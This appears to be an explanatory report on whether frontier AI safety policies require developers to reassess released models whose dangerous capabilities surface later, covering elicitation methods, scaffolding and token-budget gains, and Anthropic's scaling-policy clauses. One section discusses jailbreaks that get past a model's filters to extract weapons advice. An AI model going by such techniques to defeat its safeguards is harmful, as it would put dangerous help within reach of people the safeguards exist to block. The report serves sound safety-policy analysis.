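# Do frontier AI safety policies require developers to reassess a model whose dangerous capabilities are discovered after release?

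## What is a capability determination, and how can it become wrong after release?

A frontier safety policy is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its most capable models for the ability to help cause severe harm, and what protections it will add if it finds that ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted its first policy that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve developers had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ a good deal in wording but follow roughly the same sequence of steps.

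A capability determination is a developer's formal judgement that its AI model is above or below a capability threshold. To set the threshold, the developer starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from the model to a catastrophe, such as someone with a little laboratory training using a chatbot to grow and spread a pathogen. The threshold is the level of ability at which that path becomes realistic enough to call for stronger protection. The developer then runs evaluations to test how close a given model is to the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. The developer bases its determination on such results and any other evidence it has. It then chooses safeguards to match, which are filters on what users can ask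 for and receive, limits on who gets access, and security around the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief could run without any filter.

The three companies set their thresholds as follows.

- In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) there are four: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems placed where they could sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research and development.
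- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High (the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm) and Critical (it could open new ones), for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
- Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, define as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Since April 2026 it also has Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, for less extreme risks that it wants to catch sooner.

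The easiest threshold to compare across developers is the one for helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what the same novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold, as METR recorded it before the latest update, covers a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

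All of these describe real-world effects on people, which developers cannot test directly, so they measure proxies instead. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. OpenAI therefore makes a "holistic judgment" that also draws on expert testing and on how sound the evaluations were. A group of internal safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report, a periodic publication in which the company discusses whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds.

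OpenAI changed its determination about one model, Astra, before releasing it. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. A model meets that threshold, as OpenAI restated it on September 1, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. As evidence came in, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold, and it did so before releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections to match.

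Developers' obligations after a determination also vary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy required mitigations at each capability level, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has listed Anthropic's own plans for each threshold and recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

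### Why "below the threshold" depends on the testers

Testers have to infer a model's ability from its performance, which depends on how they word the task, what tools the model has, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Elicitation refers to the methods testers use to draw out the most a model can do. Two basic methods are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester has the model reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, in which the tester collects N answers and keeps the best.

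The effect of something as plain as best-of-N can be large. Take a model that succeeds at some step on 5% of its tries. If the tries are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, then the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A tester who asked once would probably have written down a failure. (The second condition matters a lot in biology, where a novice may have no way of telling the good protocol from the 49 bad ones.)

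Put more generally, let P(M, e) be the performance of model M under elicitation method e. The threshold concerns the highest value of P across every method that a realistic user might apply. The testers observe the highest value across the set E of methods that they tried:

measured ability = max P(M, e) over e in E ≤ max P(M, e) over all realistic methods

Adding a method to E can raise the left-hand side but never lower it. One convincing demonstration is therefore enough to show that a model is above a threshold, while showing that it is below requires the developer to make a claim about every method users might apply, including methods nobody has invented yet. In practice, a finding of "below" covers only the methods available when the developer made it. A finding of "above" can also be wrong, since a proxy may overstate the model's capability, but that mistake results in safeguards the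 model did not need.

OpenAI writes that it treats the capabilities found in a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. METR found that only seven of the twelve policies state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities.

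Developers also don't always test as thoroughly as they intend. Anthropic's running history of its policy (2026) includes a self-review from October 2024, in which the company acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model was low, and it began to track such gaps. It also reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late, and said the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations. A year of other people's work on a released model can presumably improve elicitation more than those three days did.

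This matters mainly for models close to a threshold, and there have been several. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that its deep research system, without mitigations, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A modest gain from better methods could overturn a determination like that.

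### Three ways to be wrong about an unchanged model

After release, a determination of "below" can turn out wrong although nobody has touched the model's weights.

One way a capability determination can become wrong is through improved elicitation. Suppose a developer tests a model in March and finds that it cannot troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure well enough to help a novice. In September, researchers discover that the model succeeds if it is allowed to compute for ten times as long before answering. The model already had this ability in March, but the testers lacked the method to reveal it. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, fits this category a little less neatly because it changes the model's weights. But testers who use it for elicitation train a copy to learn what the original contains, and the model that customers use stays the same.

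New scaffolding improves the software around a model, which lets the model plan, use tools and work through many steps. A model that loses track halfway through a simulated network intrusion may finish it a year later, once someone has written a program that keeps its notes, runs its commands and divides the work among several copies. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology, for example, if people can connect it to tools and equipment so that it completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Whether a model meets that description depends partly on which tools exist, and other people keep building tools after the developer has made its determination.

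User discovery covers evidence from real use, when a customer, an outside researcher or an attacker gets the model to do something its assessment did not show. For instance, a security firm might tell the developer that a model judged to be below the cyber threshold has just found and exploited an unknown flaw in a hardened web browser. This category overlaps with the other two, since the firm may well have used a clever prompt or a better scaffold, but it differs in how the developer finds out. News of such a discovery reaches the developer unprompted and is often second-hand and incomplete, so the developer must decide whether to believe it. A new elicitation method or scaffold is usually released as a general technique, in a paper or as free software, and nobody knows how it affects an older model until somebody reruns the tests. A developer that does not check may therefore have no evidence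 to respond to.

Reopening a determination means making it again for a released model that has not changed. Further training is different because it produces a modified model, which the developer can assess as such. A developer may also change a threshold, as Anthropic did in May 2026 for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old determination is then based on an outdated threshold, but nobody has learned anything new about the model.

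Some capability thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore does not fall back below these thresholds because search engines or rival chatbots have improved.

### Capability evidence and safeguard evidence

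A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model past its refusals or filters. A jailbreak often doesn't prove that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, because what the model can do is separate from how much of it the developer's safeguards allow a user to obtain.

Suppose an outsider gets past a model's filters and extracts detailed weapons advice. If the developer had already placed the model above the biological threshold, its determination remains correct, and the remedy is to repair the safeguards. If the developer had judged the model to be below the threshold and released it with lighter protection, the breach may also be evidence that the determination was wrong. It is such evidence if the advice is good enough to carry a novice past a step that the testers believed the model could not handle, but not if the advice is garbled or no better than a textbook. Someone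 therefore has to examine the quality of the output as well as how the outsider obtained it.

The companies handle evidence about capabilities separately from evidence about safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes Capabilities Reports, on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and separate Safeguards Reports, on whether the protections are strong enough. The commitment it mentions to reassess when new evidence emerges applies to safeguards. Anthropic addresses jailbreaks through its mitigations, which include red-teaming (deliberate attacks by its own or hired testers), rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and threat intelligence. In 2024 it planned to detect new jailbreaks, patch them, retrain the filters and pass hard cases to human reviewers. These steps are a sensible way to fix a vulnerability, but a team could complete them all without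 asking whether the leaked answer was better than the model's evaluations had suggested it would be.

### The documents in force

As of early December 2026 these are the current versions of the three policies.

| Company | Policy | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |

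Anthropic's policy page (2026), last updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4 as current. OpenAI's framework is the oldest and the most likely to change soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. OpenAI has not published a successor, and it judged Astra under the existing thresholds.

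Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents to meet legal duties, which are easy to confuse with their safety policies. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers statutory requirements in separate documents. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 for California's SB 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, addresses both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

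Companies' legal and voluntary documents overlap, but they don't match exactly. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's governance framework repeats the High threshold of its Preparedness Framework almost word for word, so a finding about help to novices would bear on both. The definitions of harm differ more. In the governance framework, OpenAI defines catastrophic risk to include the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define the term differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. A discovery about a released model could therefore matter under a company's legal document but not be severe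 enough for its voluntary policy to address.

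## How much more can a released model turn out to do?

Researchers have published many measurements of how much the same model improves with better methods, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics, programming and hacking competitions. Some scores did not improve and others more than doubled, and much of that variation comes from how hard the first testers tried.

### Gains measured in training compute

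In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on post-training enhancements, their term for techniques applied to a model after its main training run. They sorted these into prompting, tools, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data.

A five-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a five-point gain on a general-knowledge test, so the paper converts gains into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation has four steps.

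1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance p* with the technique.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the technique would need in training to reach p*.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Toolformer, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and Toolformer's about 1.5 × 10²². Since Toolformer did better than GPT-3, the tools helped at least as much as multiplying its training compute by roughly 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Toolformer could also use a translation system, but its translation hardly improved, so for that task the multiplier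 was about 1.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the following gains and costs for other techniques.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 or more on several benchmarks, less on others | none | 10 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on others | none | 5 to 50 |
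| A web browser | over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | 0.01% | 1 |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on maths | 10% | 1 |

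Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Many people who could never afford to train a frontier model can therefore pay to improve one. Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should treat a measured capability as a lower bound and might leave a safety buffer below the threshold.

The individual numbers are shaky, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had some incentive to pick flattering benchmarks. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting was smaller when they recalculated it with data from newer models. A huge gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. One of their methods put the gain from fine-tuning plus majority voting on a maths test at 1.2 million, and they thought some of that method's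 estimates were implausibly high. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

Researchers could not put a figure on the gain from many scaffolds, because the model cannot do the task without the scaffold and no amount of extra training would change that. One group, for example, connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment so it could plan and run chemical experiments. This kind of gain may be the most worrying for a capability threshold, because the model acquires an ability it did not have before.

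The 2023 figures are also a poor guide to the gap today. Current models reason step by step without a special prompt, so even a careless tester now gets much of the benefit that chain-of-thought prompting once added.

### New scaffolds and second evaluators

More recently, researchers have directly tested the same model with several methods. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems, calls such tests elicitation experiments. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI asks its researchers to fix a baseline, run a pilot, keep test answers out of the tuning material, and report failures as well as successes. It describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

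In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant can answer only by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In the simplest scaffold, the model repeatedly thought, acted and looked at the result. In the second, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. In the third, it played planner, worker and reviewer in turn. Starace used 139 questions and planned three attempts at each.

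Claude Opus 4.7 had the widest gap between its best and worst scaffold on the harder questions, at 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if they count as failures. The simple loop also had slightly different tools from the other two scaffolds, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the strongest Anthropic model depended most on its scaffold on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's preregistered prediction that stronger models would depend less on theirs. A better scaffold need not cost more, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was both the most accurate and the cheapest of all fifteen combinations on the harder questions.

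In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a METR researcher got a very different result when checking whether the organisation was underestimating models by running them in its own general-purpose scaffolds. The researcher compared those scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. The measure was time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, so there was no clear difference between the two. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the amount of text that Claude Code could process barely changed the result.

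These findings may differ because the gain depends mostly on how good the first scaffold was. METR had already put effort into its own scaffold, and Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in an earlier study. Starace's baseline was a default loop with its standard prompt. METR also suggests that Claude Code and Codex suit work in which a person checks in regularly, which METR's tests do not allow.

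According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, scaffolds built by outsiders raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold in late 2024. The gap has narrowed since, though AISI can't tell whether scaffolds matter less now or the benchmark is running out of hard problems. In the same data, new models with a minimal scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. An older model with a good scaffold could therefore outperform a newer one that testers had run with only a minimal scaffold.

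In other cases, a later team raised a model's published score. In the clearest example, a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues that Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives several examples of hacking scores that rose sharply when another team tried the same test. Researchers at Meta had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory-safety problem. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden string, a 2023 paper had reported success of up to 40%. Another team reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of work.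 GPT-4o came out after the 2023 paper, so part of that rise is probably due to a newer model. Petrov and Volkov do not name the models behind the Meta and Project Zero figures.

In March 2025 their organisation, Palisade Research, invited outsiders to try by co-hosting a contest with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade set the difficulty so that its own earlier agent would solve about half of the challenges, but four of the seven agents that entered solved 19. One of those four teams had spent about 500 hours building its software and another had spent 17. The teams chose their own models, so the contest doesn't isolate the effect of elicitation, but it suggests that a little effort and money can be enough to beat an evaluator's expectations.

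A second contest that month had harder challenges, and one of Palisade's agents solved only 5 of 62. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade had not built its software to do. Another team's agent solved 20. Someone who saw only Palisade's result could easily have blamed the model for the low score.

If a model's weights are public, an attacker may also be able to retrain it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end processor and no outside help, and raised an open model's success rate on exercises from a high-school hacking competition by more than 40% relative to the baseline. (A relative gain of 40% would take a model from 50% to 70%.) Some of their methods changed only how the agent worked, so customers could also use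 them on a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

### Longer runs

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to let it work for longer. Testers measure this work in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and usually cap the number to keep tests affordable.

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company, reported on tests of models released up to November 2025. They gave the models token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run under the higher cap cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, the number in the suite AISI used in later work, would cost about $3,550 for one model.

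AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, and warns that such a shift could take a model across a capability threshold. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the formula works. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. At some point on this curve an evaluator will run out of money, and a well-funded attacker may be able to afford more tokens.

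By July AISI had measured time horizons, this time defined as the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model, which it does not name, had a horizon on hacking tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. The same increase raised the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure may be partly extrapolation, since AISI has put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours. More concretely, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

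A fixed token cap underestimates a model most on long tasks, because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. As a result, the first tasks the tests cut off are the ones that matter most for a threshold about sustained, expert-level attacks. As tokens get cheaper, more people can also afford long runs, so an unchanged model becomes more useful to a poorly funded attacker even if nobody invents a new technique.

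The effect is much weaker in some fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five sets of tasks. The models attempted every task five times with no feedback and five more times being told whether each answer was right. The average gains over the usual budgets were as follows:

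| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
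| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results varied widely between models for the first two averages, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Token budgets also matter in software, despite the small gains there. Evaluators already allow millions of tokens for those tasks, and when AISI started from 1 million instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. So a developer that tested with a large budget before release is less likely to be surprised by what the model can do with a larger one.

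There is far less evidence for biology. HealthBench is the closest of these task sets, but it covers medical advice, which is quite different from laboratory work on a pathogen. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, by running a program or trying an exploit, and less where feedback is slow or missing. It probably helps less with advice on laboratory work, since an experiment can take days to fail.

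Repeated attempts raised HealthBench scores by about 14 points if only the best answer counts. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A novice who took the last answer would therefore have gained less.

Tools may matter more than budgets in biology. AISI gave models web search and biological software and tested whether they could design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. Working from high-level instructions, the models could find and fetch the DNA sequences they needed, but they struggled to finish a design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. Better software might fix this kind of weakness without any change to the model, though AISI gives no figures comparing the same model before and after such a fix.

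### From a higher score to a crossed threshold

A developer that learned of a gain like these would still have to work out whether it mattered. A twelve-point gain on a mathematics benchmark has little bearing on weapons. Even on a relevant benchmark, a higher score can exaggerate the improvement in useful work. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' software fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 33% to 62.2% on the same benchmark, so some of that rise may come from fixes that maintainers would reject.

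Trials with people come closer to what the thresholds describe. AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. This result is better evidence of how much models help novices than any benchmark score, although writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out.

Progress from one model to the next doesn't show that older models can do more. AISI estimated in earlier work that time horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, but that estimate compares successive models and doesn't measure how a model from 2024 would do today. Larger budgets also help newer models more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than most of their successors. A developer therefore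 has more reason to worry about a recent model that it tested on a small budget than about one from two years ago.

A developer cannot treat the new model's capabilities as an upper limit on the old one's. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task suite. If the latest model is found to be below a threshold, that is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that earlier models are below it too.

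These groups mostly compared a weaker method with a stronger one at about the same time. Their results show how much a first assessment can miss, but it is harder to tell how quickly outsiders find what it missed. None of the groups tested one old model every few months with the best methods then available, which would have given the most direct evidence.

### Abilities that users find

A harmless example from autumn 2026 gives some idea of how users discover what a released model can do. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, had sat unread in an online archive. The model broke the cipher in six hours. Tyson (2026), in *ChatGPT-6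 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, adds that Church gave the model only one image and one prompt.

Church said he had needed to know "very little" about code-breaking or the period. He spent some evenings going over the result and then took it to Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September. Some of them used Anthropic's models.

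The solutions fit the pattern in AISI's experiments. A decipherment is fairly easy to check, because the right one produces sensible text, and longer effort makes finding it more likely. Church told AFP that "what AI mostly brings is persistence."

None of this made a capability determination wrong, since no threshold covers old ciphers. It is also unclear how much of it counts as late discovery. OpenAI had only released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so Church and the others were probably finding out what new models could do. An older model might have failed on the same letter. But they found the ability within weeks, on problems they had picked for their own reasons, and the news came out through a hobbyist's website and the press.

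## Does Anthropic's policy commit to reopening a determination?

Anthropic's commitments on dangerous capabilities discovered after release, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, have changed since 2023. That year, the company set out specific steps for a deployed model whose abilities its testers had missed. In 2024 it dropped those steps and adopted a six-month rule that may not cover older models. Since February 2026 it has promised regular reports covering its public models, but discovering a dangerous capability in one of them does not oblige it to reassess the model or publish a report any sooner.

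These versions differ mainly in what triggers an assessment or review. An evidence trigger depends on what the developer learns about a model. A deployment trigger depends on the release or modification of a model or product. A scheduled review is due at a set time, regardless of new evidence.

### The "under-elicited" clause of 2023

Anthropic built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model belonged at ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

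The definition of ASL-3 already allowed for some later improvement. A model qualified if it had the relevant ability immediately or could gain it through post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the model's total training cost. Anthropic defined these as the best elicitation techniques it knew of at the time, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompting. An unchanged model could therefore, in principle, move up a level because Anthropic had learned of a better technique.

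Anthropic designed its evaluations as early warnings, so a model would "pass" them (succeed at the worrying tasks) somewhat before it reached the threshold. The company aimed for a safety buffer large enough that a model that had only just passed would need roughly six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Effective compute is a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. Anthropic would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so that a model in training could not cross the whole buffer between two tests. It would also test every three months to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

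The clause on released models comes near the end of this protocol. It covers the last of four situations in which a model passes an evaluation before the safeguards for the next level are ready. The clause applies if it "becomes apparent" that testers have under-elicited a deployed model and that the model can pass the evaluations. In that case, Anthropic promised to take the following steps.

1. Stop deploying the model to new customers.
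2. Check existing uses for any risk serious enough to count as a safety emergency.
3. If there is an emergency, work quickly to add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly, and support the customers affected.
4. After an emergency, carry out a detailed post-mortem and change the policy to prevent a repeat.

Withdrawing the model from existing customers "should not be necessary" in most cases, Anthropic added, because of the safety buffer.

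This is an evidence trigger, and a fairly sensitive one. The evidence could come from anyone, including a customer or an outside researcher. It only had to show that the model could pass the early-warning tests, which is easier than showing that the model had crossed the threshold itself. The halt to new customers then followed automatically, without anyone first judging how much harm the model might do.

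However, the clause applied only after somebody had established that the model could pass. It did not require Anthropic to rerun its tests in response to a plausible outside report about what Claude could do. The three-month evaluations might have filled this gap, but Anthropic did not make clear which models they covered. It said it would test "its models" during training and fine-tuning, which suggests models still in development. But the purpose it gave, keeping up with better tools, makes at least as much sense for models already released.

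The clause also dealt only with customers. If a model passed the next safety level during training, Anthropic promised to lock down access to its weights immediately and consider deleting them. The clause included no comparable promise for a deployed model, although someone who stole the weights could apply the new technique just as a customer could, and without any filters.

The policy's mild treatment of existing customers depended on the 6x buffer, which was less reliable than it appeared. Several techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance on ordinary benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. A new technique that did the same for a dangerous ability would use up the sixfold buffer by itself. The comparison is rough, partly because Anthropic's testers would already have been using some of the techniques. Anthropic also had trouble establishing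 that the buffer existed. It acknowledged in its October 2024 self-review that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to do so. Its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

In the same review, Anthropic acknowledged that its testing had lacked some elicitation techniques. That gap alone was not enough to trigger the halt, because the clause required evidence that a deployed model could pass the tests. Getting that evidence would have meant testing the model again with the missing techniques.

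### The six-month rule of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, has no clause on under-elicited models. Anthropic did not list the clause's removal among the most notable changes. It did explain that it was testing less often because a three-month interval had pushed its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

In place of the old protocol, Anthropic set up an assessment in two stages, and kept the relevant wording through version 2.2 of May 2025. It would first carry out a preliminary assessment "on both new and existing models, as needed", to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model could meet this standard in either of two ways:

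- It did notably better on automated tests in risky domains, by an amount equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing. If it met either one, it had to go through a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic hoped to finish the assessment and make the resulting decision within about a month.

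The six-month condition is the important one for a released model. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that elicitation methods include improved prompting and agent scaffolding, and linked to the paper by Davidson and colleagues. Anthropic measured the improvement in calendar time because it could not estimate the effect more precisely. The condition is therefore a scheduled review, and its date stays the same whether a new scaffold doubles a model's abilities or scaffolding does not improve at all.

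### Did the six-month rule cover older models?

The policy's wording gives good reason to think that Anthropic did commit to reopening a determination. Anthropic referred to existing models both when it introduced preliminary assessments and when it described the models that needed no further testing. It also defined a Capability Report in its glossary as a document attesting that a model is "(still)" suitable for its current safeguards, and "still" would be an odd word for a model that had never been assessed. The condition also suits released models, since prompts and scaffolds keep improving even when Anthropic trains nothing new.

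The difficulty is that the policy compares a model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Suppose Anthropic comprehensively assessed Model A on January 1 and found it below every threshold. If Anthropic assessed no other model, six months of new methods would have accumulated by July 1, and Model A would be due for another comprehensive assessment, with a decision by about August 1.

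Suppose that Anthropic also assessed a newer Model B on April 1. By July 1, only three months of methods have accumulated since the last comprehensive assessment, which was of Model B, and Model A is probably no more capable than Model B. On this reading, Model A isn't due for reassessment in July. It won't be due in October either if Anthropic comprehensively assesses another new model before then, and it will never be due as long as new models keep arriving often enough.

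The most likely reading is that the rule covered the most recently assessed model if Anthropic went six months without assessing another, but did not clearly cover earlier models. A separate six-month period for each model would cover them too. However, Anthropic never said when the period starts, and separate periods would have committed it to comprehensively reassessing every model on sale twice a year, which is a large commitment to leave implicit. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

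Testing only the newest model is a reasonable shortcut while that model is below a threshold, since earlier models are probably below it too.

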